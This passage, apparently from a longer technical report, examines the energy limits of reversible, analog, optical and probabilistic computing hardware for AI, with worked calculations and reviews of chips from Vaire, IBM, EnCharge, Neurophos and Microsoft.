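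The factor of a million assumes that the gates start at the speed where slow charging saves nothing. Ordinary chips leave their gates idle for much of each clock cycle, so the gates have more room to slow down. A gate from the table that ramps up in 20 nanoseconds and down in 20 more completes 25 million cycles per second, 1/73 of what the H100's clock allows. A thousandfold speedup over the H100 at the same 700 watts would then take 73,000 times as many gates, before counting any extra gates for uncomputing. This would require the silicon of 73,000 H100s, each running on less than 10 milliwatts.

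Such a machine would not answer a single user a thousand times faster. If a model has 100 layers, and each layer needs 150 gates to switch one after another at 20 nanoseconds each, the 15,000 steps take 0.3 milliseconds per token. That is about seven times faster than the 2.15 milliseconds measured on the B300, but about 140 times slower than a thousandfold speedup would require.

### How the advantage grows with size

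The square-root rule explains an older result about how throughput grows with machine size. In a machine packed evenly with gates, the number of gates N is proportional to volume V, while cooling limits power P to an amount proportional to surface area A. A reversible machine's throughput therefore grows as √(AV), compared with A for an ordinary machine. Michael Frank, who now works at Vaire, proposed architectures with this scaling. Earley later argued from thermodynamics and quantum mechanics that no machine can scale better, except at extremely small or large sizes.

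Doubling a machine's width makes an ordinary computer four times as fast and a reversible one 5.7 times as fast. The reversible computer's advantage grows as the square root of the width, so it reaches a thousandfold at a million times the width where the two perform equally. If they performed equally at one millimeter, the reversible computer would have to be a kilometer wide to be a thousand times as fast as an ordinary one of the same size.

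If a computer dissipated no energy as heat, its throughput could grow in proportion to its volume. Edward Fredkin and Toffoli described such a computer, in which frictionless billiard balls calculate by bouncing off each other and off walls. Bennett calculated that even the gravitational effect of turbulence in the atmospheres of nearby stars would scramble the balls' paths within a few hundred collisions. Correcting the errors would mean discarding information, which produces heat.

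Reversible processors are also slow to exchange data with each other. In the second part of her study, Earley models processors that step backward almost as readily as forward, with only a weak push to move them ahead. If the push produces one net step per thousand attempts, a processor working alone runs at a thousandth of its full rate. But two processors that must reach the same point at the same time to exchange data do so at only about a millionth of the full rate. Earley shows that no design avoids this penalty entirely, although a machine can reduce it by letting only a few processors share data at once and giving them more of the power. The slowdown is a problem for neural networks, which constantly combine results from different processors.

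### Leakage

Slower operations give transistors more time to leak. If leakage draws a power L, the energy per operation is

E = b/T + L × T

where b/T is the charging loss. Slowing down reduces the first term and increases the second. Their sum is smallest when the two are equal, so at its most efficient speed an adiabatic circuit loses half of its energy to leakage. Running it more slowly than that wastes energy.

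Frank and Edwards used this condition to model future chips, with transistor data from the industry's roadmap. At standard voltages, they found throughput gains of up to 21 times over ordinary circuits, using 2022 transistors at 0.18 watts per square centimeter. The H100 releases almost 500 times as much heat per unit of area. When they chose the voltage for best throughput, the gain reached 104 times for 2028 transistors, again at low power.

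Frank and Edwards's largest figures are for chips that run at about a quarter of a volt and use only 0.01 watts each. Adiabatic circuits were then about 400 times as efficient as ordinary ones at the same voltage, and 2,400 times as efficient as ordinary circuits at the standard voltages planned for the end of the roadmap. It would take 70,000 such chips to use as much power as one H100. They call the results preliminary, and the factor of 2,400 depends on thermal noise not yet being a problem at about 27 kT per transistor channel.

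Leakage also limits the machine with 73,000 chips' worth of gates. Its power budget was slightly less than 10 milliwatts per chip, and an H100's 80 billion transistors would leak about that much even if they were the least leaky modern type. Colder transistors leak less, but the saving has to cover the energy used by the refrigerator.

### A power supply that takes energy back

In an adiabatic chip, the power supply is also the clock. It has to raise and lower the voltage for every gate in step and store the returning charge until the next cycle. Designers usually use a resonator, a circuit in which energy flows back and forth between a coil and the capacitance of the logic.

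A resonator with quality factor Q loses a fraction 2π/Q of its stored energy each cycle. At a Q of 3,000 the loss is 0.2%, so the stored energy could drive about 480 cycles. A thousandfold saving would take a Q of at least 6,300, even if the logic itself lost nothing. Frank's team at Sandia simulated a resonator with a Q of about 3,000, but only with a simple stand-in for the logic. Coils made from a chip's thin metal layers usually have a Q of 10 to 20, which limits the saving to about two- or threefold.

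The shape of the voltage wave also affects energy use. Ideally the wave is a trapezoid, in which the voltage rises steadily, stays flat while the next stage switches, and then falls. A simple resonator produces a sine wave. Frank's design approximates the trapezoid by adding together several resonators tuned to odd multiples of the basic frequency. Pyrzowski and colleagues found that, in their simpler circuits, a trapezoid used up to 1.32 times as much energy as a sine wave, and the best wave was nearly a triangle, probably because those circuits gain more from a slower ramp than from a flat top.

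The load on the resonator also changes with the data, because different numbers of gates charge in each cycle. These changes set off unwanted oscillations, which the designer has to damp with resistors that turn some energy into heat. *Kinetic Inductors Enable Reversible Logic* (2026) analyzes a circuit that includes both losses and finds that they total about one-thirtieth of the energy entering the logic, while the rest carries over to the next cycle.

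### Vaire's Ice River chip

Engineers at MIT built reversible chips in the 1990s. Kahn (2025) reports in *Startup working on ‘reversible computing’ chip for AI* that extra components and longer circuit paths used up some of the energy those chips saved. In 2020, Sandia sent a test chip for manufacture. In Science News' *This experimental computer chip reuses energy*, Frank says Vaire's Ice River was the first chip to combine reversible logic with a resonating power supply on the same piece of silicon.

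Vaire tested its Ice River chip, made on a 22-nanometer process, in August 2025. Quantum Zeitgeist's *Vaire A British Startup Validates Reversible Computing* reports that it ran at 500 megahertz, with an energy-recovery factor of 1.77 for an array of capacitors and 1.41 for an adder. Vaire's *The Technology of Near-Zero Energy Computing* defines this factor, R, as the energy used by the logic in a cycle divided by the energy lost as heat. The fraction of energy recovered is 1 − 1/R, so an ordinary chip, which has an R of 1, recovers none.

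| Case | Recovery factor | Energy saved |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation before the test | 2 | 50% |
| Capacitor array, measured | 1.77 | 44% |
| Adder, measured | 1.41 | 29% |
| Thousandfold improvement | 1,000 | 99.9% |

The adder's figure matches the saving of about 30% that Science News reports. Quantum Zeitgeist also says that the capacitor array reclaimed 1.77 times the energy an ordinary circuit would dissipate, but no circuit can recover more energy than it received. The capacitor array contains no logic, so it mainly tests the resonator and the wires. The adder's lower figure probably reflects losses in its transistors.

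What the 30% means depends on what Vaire compared the chip with. Quantum Zeitgeist describes the reference as a standard driver that sends the circuit a square wave, while Science News describes it as a regular chip doing the same computation. A reversible adder needs extra transistors, so beating the same adder driven by a square wave is easier than beating the best ordinary adder. In *Vaire tips ‘reversible computing’ circuit that recycles 50% of energy*, Clarke quotes Earley as saying that the team put most of its effort into the resonator and kept the logic "relatively simple and unoptimized."

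Before the test, Neal Anderson, an engineer at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, told Kahn that a significant step would require a chip with reversible circuits and clocking to use less energy than a conventional chip with standard circuits and clocking on the same computation. Ice River meets this standard if Science News describes the comparison correctly, but not if it was compared with the same adder using a different driver.

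Earley told Clarke that Vaire planned a second chip that would concentrate on the logic and aim to be competitive in performance, power and area. The company is also aiming for a 1-gigahertz clock. In 2025 it expected to have a commercially competitive chip by 2027 or 2028. AI Infra Summit's *Vaire Computing* gives a later, less specific target of production "this decade." t3n's *Chips mit recycelter Energie* (2026), published in September, still described the company as having a promising component that needed further demonstrations. The recent articles listed on Vaire's website, the latest also from September 2026, include no results from a second chip.

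### Do the practical losses cancel the gain?

Frank, who has made the strongest case for the technology, calls it "the only future for general digital computing" in *Reversible Computing* (2021). He argues that only reversible circuits can reuse the energy needed to resist thermal noise. He and Edwards estimate that the industry's roadmap offers ordinary logic only about another factor of two. Frank and Earley both have a stake in the outcome through Vaire, but this part of their case rests on physics that their critics rarely dispute.

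The objections to reversible computing concern devices, speed and storage. The measured energy saving for an adder is a factor of 1.41, and simulations of gates in newer processes give 4 to 5. The analysis that recovered 29 of every 30 units of energy would correspond to a factor of 30. The models that reach several hundred assume a nearly perfect power supply, which nobody has built at the scale of a chip. The extra logic that reversible circuits need also reduces the saving. *RENESIS* presents a design tool that converts ordinary circuits into reversible ones and calculates how much of the recovered energy each circuit uses for scratch bits, leftover outputs and uncomputing.

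Vitányi objects that running slowly defeats the purpose of saving energy, which is to compute faster. Under the square-root rule, this objection does not hold for work that many gates can share, which includes most of the arithmetic in neural networks. Kahn quotes Vaire's chief executive, Rodolfo Rosini, as saying that the company's main innovation was to apply the idea to GPUs, whereas earlier projects had tried to match fast single processors. The remaining problem is the cost of the silicon. Aatmesh Shrivastava, a computer engineer at Northeastern University, told Science News that packing cool chips closely can make up for their slowness but raises the cost.

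Stacking would provide some of the extra gates. Twenty layers with the same total power as one would give √20, or about 4.5, times the throughput. If together they released the H100's 86 watts per square centimeter, the bottom layer would be about 33 °C hotter than the top one, by the formula used earlier for stacked chips. A hundred layers would give ten times the throughput, but the bottom layer would be 170 °C hotter than the top one unless coolant flowed between the layers.

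Storage is the hardest of the three problems for AI. In the example with 200 users, lossless reversible logic would improve the energy per token only 1.2-fold. Recovering energy from the wires inside the memory would help more, because they use about 3 of the 3.4 picojoules needed to read a bit. If slow charging cut the energy lost in those wires tenfold, reading a bit would take about 0.7 picojoules, about a fifth as much. But opening a row of memory cells alone takes 0.18 picojoules per bit, 30 times the 6 femtojoules that a thousandfold improvement allows. The memory cells would therefore have to return their energy too, and Ice River's adder and capacitors don't test that.

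## Analog computing with electric currents and light

A reversible chip recovers the energy of its switches but still needs thousands of switches to multiply two numbers. An analog chip represents numbers as voltages, currents or the brightness of light beams, and uses a law of physics to multiply them. A few movements of charge replace the switches. The memory cell that stores a weight can also do the multiplication, so the weight doesn't have to move to a separate circuit.

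### Multiplying with a grid of resistors

Imagine a grid of horizontal and vertical wires with a resistor at each crossing. Each resistor's conductance G, which measures how easily current passes through it, represents a weight. The voltage V on each horizontal wire represents an input. By Ohm's law, the current through a resistor is G × V. The currents that enter a vertical wire add up, because charge can't accumulate there, so the total current in column j is

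Iⱼ = G₁ⱼV₁ + G₂ⱼV₂ + … + GₙⱼVₙ

This sum is one entry in the product of a matrix and a vector, the operation that makes up most of a neural network's arithmetic. All the columns work at once, so a grid of 256 rows and 256 columns does 65,536 multiplications in one step.

Suppose inputs of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 volts are applied across conductances of 10, 20 and 5 microsiemens. The resulting currents are 1, 4 and 1.5 microamperes, which add up to 6.5 microamperes in the column. An analog-to-digital converter (ADC) at the end of the column turns that total into a digital number. To represent negative weights, a chip can use two columns and subtract one current from the other.

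The resistors in this example also release 1.35 microwatts of heat, so a 100-nanosecond reading uses 135 femtojoules, or 45 per multiplication. Rubin uses about 206 femtojoules for an FP8 multiplication and addition at its peak. Lower voltages, higher resistances and shorter pulses reduce the heat in the grid, but they also weaken the signal.

Using capacitors avoids the steady current. Each input charges a capacitor whose size represents the weight. The circuit then connects all the capacitors to one wire, and they share charge until the wire's voltage settles at the average of the input voltages, weighted by capacitor size. Gonugondla, Sakr and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits on Energy-Delay-Accuracy of In-memory Architectures in Inference Applications*, compared this method with one in which memory cells drain charge from a wire. They found that sharing charge works better when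 the result has to be accurate, and draining charge works better when it doesn't.

### The energy of each extra bit

Thermal noise, with its variance of kT/C, leaves a random error in any voltage that a capacitor stores. This error sets a minimum energy for reading a voltage to B bits, as follows:

1. Reading B bits means telling apart 2ᴮ levels. If the voltage range is V, neighboring levels are V/2ᴮ apart.
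2. Rounding to the nearest level already causes an error, with a variance of one-twelfth of the gap squared, or V²/(12 × 4ᴮ).
3. If the thermal noise may be as large as the rounding error, kT/C = V²/(12 × 4ᴮ).
4. Rearranging gives CV² = 12 kT × 4ᴮ.
5. Charging the capacitor across its whole range takes an energy of CV² from the supply.

The minimum is therefore

E = 12 kT × 4ᴮ

Each extra bit halves the gap between levels, which cuts the tolerable noise variance to a quarter and requires a capacitor four times as large. At room temperature, the minimum energy is 0.013 femtojoules for 4 bits, 3.3 for 8 bits and 830 for 12 bits.

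Circuit designers usually write the same floor as 8kT × SNR, where SNR is the ratio of signal power to noise power, as in *Data Conversion in Area-Constrained Applications* (2019). The two expressions are equal because an ideal B-bit converter has an SNR of 1.5 × 4ᴮ for a sine wave that fills its range. According to *Mirage* (2023), a paper on an optical chip, engineers widely accept this floor for converters that take up to about 100 million readings per second, while transistor quality limits most faster ones.

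The floor is less fundamental than Landauer's. It assumes that the capacitor's energy becomes heat, and adiabatic charging could recover some of it.

### Why wide sums need more bits

Each column needs only one analog-to-digital conversion for all its multiplications. With 256 rows, the 3.3 femtojoules for an 8-bit conversion come to 0.013 femtojoules per multiplication and addition. That is about 16,000 times less than the 200 femtojoules those two operations take at the baseline of 100 femtojoules each.

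However, an exact sum has far more than 8 bits. Multiplying an 8-bit input by a 4-bit weight gives a 12-bit product, and adding 256 such products takes another 8 bits, for a total of 20. The thermal floor for a 20-bit reading is 55 nanojoules, or 213 picojoules per multiplication and addition, about a thousand times what Rubin uses.

Neural networks don't need the exact sum. The largest possible sum grows in proportion to the number of terms, N, but a typical sum grows only as √N, because positive and negative terms partly cancel. Gonugondla and colleagues therefore set the converter's range to four standard deviations on either side of zero and clip the rare sums outside it. In their example, with 7-bit inputs and weights, an 8-bit converter is then enough for a column of any length. Keeping the exact sum would take 16 to 20 bits, and dropping the lowest bits without clipping would take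 11 to 13.

Whether longer columns save energy depends on how much error the network tolerates. The table shows the effect of quadrupling a column's length at the thermal floor.

| What must stay the same | Extra bits | Energy per multiplication |
|---|---|---|
| Error relative to a typical sum, with clipping | 0 | a quarter |
| Absolute error, with clipping | 1 | unchanged |
| Absolute error, without clipping | 2 | four times |

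Language models make clipping harder because a few of their internal values are far larger than the rest. A converter with enough range for these outliers must also resolve the ordinary values, which fill only a small part of that range. *Investigating Energy Bounds of Analog Compute-in-Memory with Local Normalization* (Rojkov, Ranjan and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving each cell an adjustable connection to the column wire, so that numbers with different exponents can share the wire without shrinking the signal. In the paper's model, this lowers the required resolution by at least 1.5 bits, and by more than 6 bits for data with outliers like those in language models. It reduces total energy by 23% for FP4 numbers. The energy figures are calculated from formulas, and the group has simulated the layout of a single cell but not built a chip.

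### Real converters

Rojkov and colleagues also use a formula for the energy of good existing converters, which earlier researchers fitted to published designs:

E = (100 fF × B + 1 aF × 4ᴮ) × V²

Here fF and aF are femtofarads and attofarads, and V is 0.9 volts. The first term covers the circuitry that works out each bit, and the second covers thermal noise. The two terms are equal at about 10 bits.

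| Bits | Thermal floor | Real converter | Ratio | Real converter, per multiplication in a column of 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.013 fJ | 320 fJ | 25,000 | 1.3 fJ |
| 8 | 3.3 fJ | 700 fJ | 210 | 2.7 fJ |
| 10 | 52 fJ | 1,700 fJ | 32 | 6.5 fJ |
| 12 | 830 fJ | 14,600 fJ | 17 | 57 fJ |

At the precisions neural networks use, thermal noise accounts for very little of a converter's energy. A thousandfold gain over the baseline would leave 0.1 femtojoules per operation, or 51 femtojoules for the 512 operations in a column of 256 weights. An 8-bit conversion today uses 14 times that amount, but the thermal minimum is about 16 times below it. Better converters could therefore allow a thousandfold gain in multiplication by stored weights, but only if the grid, input drivers and control circuits used almost no energy.

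The gap also reduces the energy saved by a common remedy, replacing one fine reading with several coarse ones. *Mirage* does this with remainders. For example, the remainders after dividing by 7, 8 and 9 identify any whole number from 0 to 503, so two 3-bit readings and one 4-bit reading can replace a 9-bit one. At the thermal floor, the three coarse readings would take about 700 times less energy. With real converters, they take 810 femtojoules instead of 940.

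*Compute SNR-Optimal Analog-to-Digital Converters for Analog In-Memory Computing* (Kavishwar and Shanbhag, 2025) reports that converters account for up to 60% of the energy in leading analog in-memory chips. Such a chip would be at most 2.5 times as efficient if its converters used no energy. Kavishwar and Shanbhag propose matching the converter's levels to the values that a sum can actually take. For example, a column that adds 256 products of single bits can only give a whole number from 0 to 256. In simulations, this let the converter use 3 fewer bits and also improved accuracy. Removing 3 bits would cut the converter's energy by a factor of 64 if thermal noise were the limit, but by the formula above, going from 8 bits to 5 saves 42%.

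### What the measured chips achieve

Chip designers state efficiency in TOPS per watt, or trillions of operations per joule. Rubin's peak is 9.7 at FP8 and 19 at FP4. The table lists analog chips with 8-bit inputs whose makers have measured them. The figures for the three older chips come from a comparison in *3D-NAND-CIM* (Narayanan, Vasilopoulos and colleagues, 2026), and all the figures cover only multiplication by stored weights.

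| Chip | Where it stores weights | Number of weights | Network it ran | Trillion operations per joule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mythic, 2022 | flash memory | 76 million | detecting body poses | 5.2 |
| IBM speech chip, 2023 | phase-change memory | 8.5 million | speech recognition | 20 |
| IBM Hermes, 2023 | phase-change memory | 4 million | classifying small images | 9.8 |
| MEGATRON, 2026 | phase-change memory | 2 million | none on the chip | 18.9 to 57.5 |
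| IBM and Micron, 2026 | flash memory | 24 million | classifying small images | 4.2 |

Phase-change memory stores a value by varying how much of a small piece of material is crystallized, which changes its resistance. The IBM and Micron chip uses flash memory, the kind found in phones. It consists of a 14-nanometer logic chip bonded to a flash wafer, with each cell set to one of 16 conductances. Its multiplications were about as accurate as those of a digital chip with 3-bit weights. In tests of a neural network, the chip did the multiplications and ordinary software did the rest. On CIFAR-10, a standard test with ten kinds of small pictures, the network classified 95.96% correctly, compared with 96.39% when run entirely in software. With a hundred kinds, accuracy was 76.57%, compared with 79.8% in software.

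*MEGATRON* (Nadalini, Garofalo and colleagues, 2026) describes a test chip of the same name from the University of Bologna and STMicroelectronics. In measurements, the chip performed 57.5 trillion operations per joule when it processed a steady stream of inputs and 18.9 trillion when it processed one vector at a time, as in generating text for a single user. Its weights have a precision of about 4 bits. The chip is too small for a language model, so the group modeled a larger version running one layer of one with 135 million weights. When reading a prompt, analog multiplication sped up the multiplications by weights about 60-fold, but the whole layer ran only 2.5 times as fast. When generating text, the layer used about 10.5 times less energy, mainly because the chip no longer fetched weights from external memory.

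Digital circuits that add up products inside the memory array and need no ADC are now strong competitors to analog chips. Nadalini and colleagues report that their analog chip is 5.9 times as efficient as one such digital chip after adjusting for precision, but they compare it with the digital chip's 1-bit mode. The same adjustment applied to the 4-bit mode reduces the lead to 1.5 times. Narayanan and colleagues list a newer digital design that reaches 63 trillion operations per joule with 8-bit weights, more than any analog chip in the table, though this figure excludes the energy of reloading the weights.

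Density favors analog chips more clearly. That digital design holds 137,000 weights per square millimeter, while the IBM and Micron chip holds 4.8 million. At the analog chip's density, the 70 billion weights of the earlier example would fill about 140 square centimeters, or 17 chips the size of an H100. Converters, drivers and control circuits would take up nearly all of that area, since the flash cells alone would fit in 7 square centimeters.

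An analog grid replaces both the reading of the weights and the arithmetic done with them. For one token of that model, this would take 33 millijoules at the IBM and Micron chip's efficiency, or 7 millijoules at MEGATRON's single-vector efficiency. The chip would still have to read the stored context from ordinary memory, because the context changes too often for cells that are slow to rewrite. The digital example needs 2.8 joules for a single user, so the total energy per token, including the context, would fall 30- to 50-fold. If 200 users shared the digital chip, the gain would be at most 1.5-fold.

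### Commercial analog chips

EnCharge AI, a California startup, computes with charge on capacitors. Its EN100 laptop card offers up to 200 trillion operations per second within 8.25 watts, according to SiliconANGLE (2025). That is 24 trillion operations per joule, about 2.5 times Rubin's FP8 peak. EnCharge AI's *EN100* gives a higher figure, up to 40 trillion per joule at 8 bits, but only for the computing cores. These are the company's own numbers. *EnCharge brings analog compute to M.2* (Peddie, 2026) still described 200 trillion at 8.25 watts as a target in November 2026, a year and a half after the announcement.

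TetraMem, another California company, stores weights in resistive memory, whose cells change resistance in response to a voltage pulse. Evertiq's *TetraMem announces 22nm RRAM analog IMC SoC milestone* (2026) reports that the company has made and begun testing a 22-nanometer chip for uses such as audio and wearable devices. TetraMem sent its 12-nanometer successor to the factory in October. Peddie's *TetraMem 12nm analog chip* (2026) lists a target of 50 to 80 trillion operations per joule for the newer chip and a capacity of 64 million 4-bit weights. An 8-billion-weight language model would need 125 of these chips. Mythic, which made the oldest chip in the table, is now working with Videantis to combine analog and digital computing (Harold, *Mythic and Videantis*, 2026).

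All of these companies have to cope with imperfect memory cells. The survey *Analog and hybrid computing in the 21st century* (Ulmann, Bournez and colleagues, 2026) describes how conductances differ from cell to cell and drift over time. A network trained in software loses accuracy when its weights are loaded onto a chip, so engineers have to train or at least fine-tune it on the particular chip that will run it, and may have to recalibrate it later. Rewriting the weights takes energy and wears out the cells.

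The survey also describes an "ADC wall", where converting signals to digital takes more energy and area than the analog computation. An ideal chip would keep its signals analog through all the layers of a network and convert only the final answer, but noise makes this difficult. If each of 100 layers adds independent error of equal variance, the variance at the end is 100 times that of one layer. Restoring the accuracy of a single layer would take capacitors 100 times as large in every layer.

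### Solving equations in one step

A grid can also reverse a multiplication, finding the vector x for which Ax = b when the matrix A and the vector b are known. The conductances represent A, and input currents represent b. Amplifiers feed their output voltages back into the grid, and these voltages change until the grid's currents cancel the input currents. The final voltages represent x.

The Chinese company Anatrix has put this idea on a chip, the AX100, which came back from the factory in October 2026. Global Times reports that it solved a matrix equation in under 100 nanoseconds. Anatrix also tested the method on two AI models, where it cut the computation needed to update the weights by 92% and 56%. The company ran these tests itself, and the report omits the size of the matrix, the precision of the answer and the energy used. The settling time also excludes the work of writing the matrix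 into the cells, which grows with the number of entries.

Precision is less of an obstacle here than in multiplication because the solver can correct its own errors. It finds a rough x, a more precise circuit calculates how far Ax is from b, and the solver uses the difference to correct x. If each pass shrinks the error 16-fold, six passes give 24 bits. Thermal noise sets a minimum energy of 14 microjoules for a single 24-bit reading, but less than a tenth of a femtojoule for six 4-bit readings. Ulmann and colleagues conclude that converters with 4 to 8 bits are enough for such solvers. The method works poorly for matrices where a small error in the conductances causes a large error in the answer.

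Other analog machines solve differential equations with circuits whose voltages follow the same equations. The survey reports tests of REDAC, a machine made by the German company anabrid, where several of the survey's writers work. On three small problems, REDAC was 1.7 to 3.6 times faster than a laptop processor. It also used an estimated 1.8 to 3.8 times less energy, but its energy use was calculated from the power ratings of its parts, while the processor's was measured. On a fourth problem, a simulation of three qubits, REDAC was slower than the processor and used more energy.

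### Multiplying with light

There are two ways to multiply numbers with light. In the simpler method, a beam whose brightness represents the input passes through an element that transmits a fraction of it equal to the weight. The brightness of the light that emerges is the product, and a detector that collects several beams adds their brightnesses. *Dynamic Precision Analog Computing for Neural Networks* (2021) describes a version that uses many wavelengths at once to multiply a matrix by a vector in one clock cycle.

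The other method uses interference. When two light waves with amplitudes a and b meet at a half-silvered mirror, the waves that leave it have amplitudes (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. A detector responds to the square of the amplitude, so the difference between two detectors is

(a + b)²/2 − (a − b)²/2 = 2ab

which is twice the product.

Light has its own noise floor, because photons arrive at random. A detector that receives n photons on average gets a count that varies by about √n, so the variance is n. The rounding error of a B-bit reading has a variance of n²/(12 × 4ᴮ). Setting the two equal gives

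n = 12 × 4ᴮ photons

This is the thermal formula with the energy of a photon in place of kT. At a wavelength of 1.3 micrometers, a photon has an energy of 37 kT, so the minimum energy is 37 times the thermal minimum. A 4-bit reading takes about 3,100 photons, or 0.47 femtojoules, and an 8-bit reading takes 790,000, or 120 femtojoules.

### Does light beat the Landauer limit?

As in an electrical grid, one reading can measure the sum of many products. A 4-bit reading of a sum with 10,000 terms needs about a third of a photon per term. In 2022 a group at Cornell University built an optical network that recognized handwritten digits with about 90% accuracy using 0.66 detected photons per multiplication. In 2019 Ryan Hamerly and colleagues at MIT calculated that an optical network could use as little as 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules of light for each multiplication and addition, which they described as below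 the Landauer limit for digital circuits.

At the earlier estimate of 512 erasures per 8-bit multiplication, the limit for a digital multiplier is 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁸ joules, about 30 times Hamerly's figure of 5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules. Hamerly's figure is still 17 times kT ln 2, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit.

With enough terms, the light energy per multiplication could also fall below kT ln 2. For 4-bit readings, this happens at about 160,000 terms. Landauer's principle still holds because it limits erasures, and the light never stores each product as a separate bit that the machine must later erase. Only the final sum becomes bits. Erasing its 4 bits takes at least 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰ joules, while the detector has absorbed about 40,000 times as much light energy. The inputs also occupy memory, and erasing 160,000 random 4-bit inputs would release at least 1.9 femtojoules, four times the energy of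 the light. A matrix with many rows would use the same inputs many times, spreading that energy over more multiplications.

These figures count only the light. Electronics must also set the brightness of each beam and read the detectors. A real 8-bit conversion takes 700 femtojoules, about six times the minimum light energy needed for the same reading.

### Microsoft's and Neurophos's optical processors

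Microsoft's analog optical computer, described in *Nature* in September 2025, avoids most conversions between analog and digital. Tiny LEDs represent the values, a panel of adjustable pixels multiplies them by weights, and light sensors add up the results. Analog electronics then pass the sums back to the LEDs, and the loop repeats until the values stop changing. The machine converts only the final values to digital.

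The hardware works, but with only 256 weights at a time. It classified simple images and solved small optimization problems, while a larger medical-imaging task ran on a digital simulation of the machine. Microsoft projects that a mature version would reach about 500 trillion operations per joule with 8-bit weights, some 50 times Rubin's FP8 peak, but nobody has measured that efficiency.

Neurophos, a startup in Austin, Texas, plans a processor that would compete directly with GPUs. TechSpot reports a projected speed of 470 × 10¹⁵ operations per second with 4-bit numbers, at 1 to 2 kilowatts. This would be 235 to 470 trillion operations per joule, or 12 to 24 times Rubin's peak FP4 efficiency. The company is still building a proof-of-concept chip and doesn't expect to ship before 2028.

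The design depends on light modulators about 10,000 times smaller than conventional ones, so that a 1,000 by 1,000 grid fits on one chip. At the planned 56 gigahertz, one grid would do 1.1 × 10¹⁷ operations per second, so the projected total would take four grids. But TechSpot says only one fits on the first-generation die, and doesn't explain the difference.

Most of the chip's energy would go into converting between light and electronics. Four grids would make 2.2 × 10¹⁴ output readings per second. By the formula for real converters, 4-bit readings at that rate would take 73 watts, and the input drivers would add about half that. But the formula describes slower circuits. *Power Scaling in High Speed Analog-to-Digital Converters using Photonic Time Stretch Technique* (2009) reports that in fast converters, the energy of each conversion rises roughly in proportion to speed. If the readings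 and input drivers took ten times as much energy at 56 gigahertz, together they would use about 1.1 kilowatts, the low end of the projected power for the whole chip.

Loading a million 4-bit weights into a grid from external memory also uses energy, about 20 microjoules at 5 picojoules per bit. At 2 kilowatts, the projected efficiency implies 8.5 nanojoules for each vector that passes through the grid, so about 2,400 vectors would have to use the same weights before the computing took as much energy as the loading. A long prompt can supply that many tokens at once, and Neurophos is aiming first at prompt processing, the stage before a language model begins generating text.

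## Computing with thermal noise

Analog chips spend much of their energy keeping signals well above thermal noise. Some engineers propose instead building circuits so weak that noise flips them, and using the flips as the random choices that AI models need.

### Where AI models use randomness

A language model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the computer then picks one at random according to those probabilities. Diffusion models, which generate images, start from noise and remove it in steps. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* (2026) splits each step into two parts. A neural network estimates what a cleaner image would look like, and a sampler draws the next image at random around that estimate.

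Ordinary logic is deterministic, so a digital chip usually gets its random numbers from a formula whose outputs look random. If the formula takes 30 simple operations at 100 femtojoules each, a random number takes 3 picojoules. Choosing a token requires one random number. The arithmetic and memory reads for that token take 82 millijoules in the earlier example with 200 users, about 27 billion times as much. Random numbers that took no energy would therefore save almost nothing in an ordinary language model.

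Sampling hardware can save a lot of energy only if it takes over work that the neural network does now. That requires a model whose output is a random sample from a physical circuit, so that the circuit's fluctuations replace multiplications. *From Independent to Correlated Diffusion* argues that the mathematics of diffusion does not fix how the work is divided between the network and the sampling. Designers gave most of it to the network because of the hardware they had.

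### Three p-bits that draw an image

A probabilistic bit, or p-bit, is a circuit that flips randomly between two values, with an input that controls how often it takes each one. If the values are +1 and −1 and the input is I, the usual rule is

P(+1) = 1/(1 + exp(−2I))

An input of 0 gives even odds, and an input of 1 gives +1 88% of the time.

In a network called a Boltzmann machine, each p-bit's input is a weighted sum of its neighbors' values. Left to run, the network visits each pattern with probability proportional to exp(−E), where E is the pattern's energy in units of kT. Suppose three p-bits in a row stand for three pixels, with +1 for white and −1 for black, and a weight of 1 links each pixel to the next. The energy is

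E = −(x₁x₂ + x₂x₃)

so patterns in which neighbors match have the lowest energy.

| Pattern | E | exp(−E) | Probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| All white or all black (2 patterns) | −2 | 7.39 | 38.8% |
| One end differs (4 patterns) | 0 | 1 | 5.2% |
| Only the middle differs (2 patterns) | 2 | 0.135 | 0.7% |

The probabilities come from dividing each exp(−E) by the total over all eight patterns, 19.05. The p-bits reach them without calculating that total:

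1. Start with any pattern, such as white, black, white.
2. Update the middle pixel. Both neighbors are white, so its input is 2 and it turns white 98% of the time.
3. Update both ends at once, since no weight connects them. Each takes the middle pixel's color 88% of the time.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3.

After step 3, all three pixels match with probability 0.881², or 77.6%, as in the table. This procedure is called Gibbs sampling. Training a Boltzmann machine means adjusting the weights until its most common patterns resemble the training images. A black-and-white image of 784 pixels has about 10²³⁶ possible patterns, too many to list, but each update still depends only on a pixel's neighbors.

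### Resetting, reading and waiting

If E is the real energy of a circuit, the three pixels have an average energy of 0 when they start from a random pattern and −1.52 kT once they settle. Switching the weights on suddenly releases the difference as heat, and every restart releases it again. Switching them on slowly would release less. After the circuit settles, its fluctuations release no net heat, but a computer that stores the patterns must eventually erase them. Each pattern carries 2.05 bits of information, so erasing it releases at least 1.42 kT.

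A p-bit is easier to read than an analog voltage because it has only two values, so it needs no ADC. The result still has to travel through wires, and sending one bit to another chip takes about 8 picojoules. Tasks that need an average instead of a single sample also need many readings. The error of an average over n independent samples shrinks as 1/√n, so an error of 1/16 can take 256 samples and an error of 1/256 can take 65,536. Each extra bit of precision quadruples the work, as it does in an ADC limited by thermal noise.

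The samples must also be independent, but after one round of updates the middle pixel's color is still strongly correlated with its previous color. In the example, the correlation is multiplied by 0.73 each round and takes 15 rounds to drop below 1%. With weights of 3, the machine draws a uniform image 99.5% of the time, but the correlation takes about 930 rounds to drop that far. To change color, the pixels have to pass through a mixed pattern, which the stronger weights make rare.

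The better a single Boltzmann machine fits complicated data, the longer it takes to produce an independent sample. Jelinčič, Lockwood and colleagues (2025) call this the mixing-expressivity tradeoff in *An efficient probabilistic hardware architecture for diffusion-like models*.

Some machines use continuously varying voltages instead of p-bits. Multiplying every force and the noise power in such a machine by ten, for example, makes it settle ten times faster without changing the probabilities, but also produces ten times as much heat per sample. *Adding noise and scaling forces to speed up the Langevin clock* (2026) develops this approach.

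### Whitelam's simulated image generator

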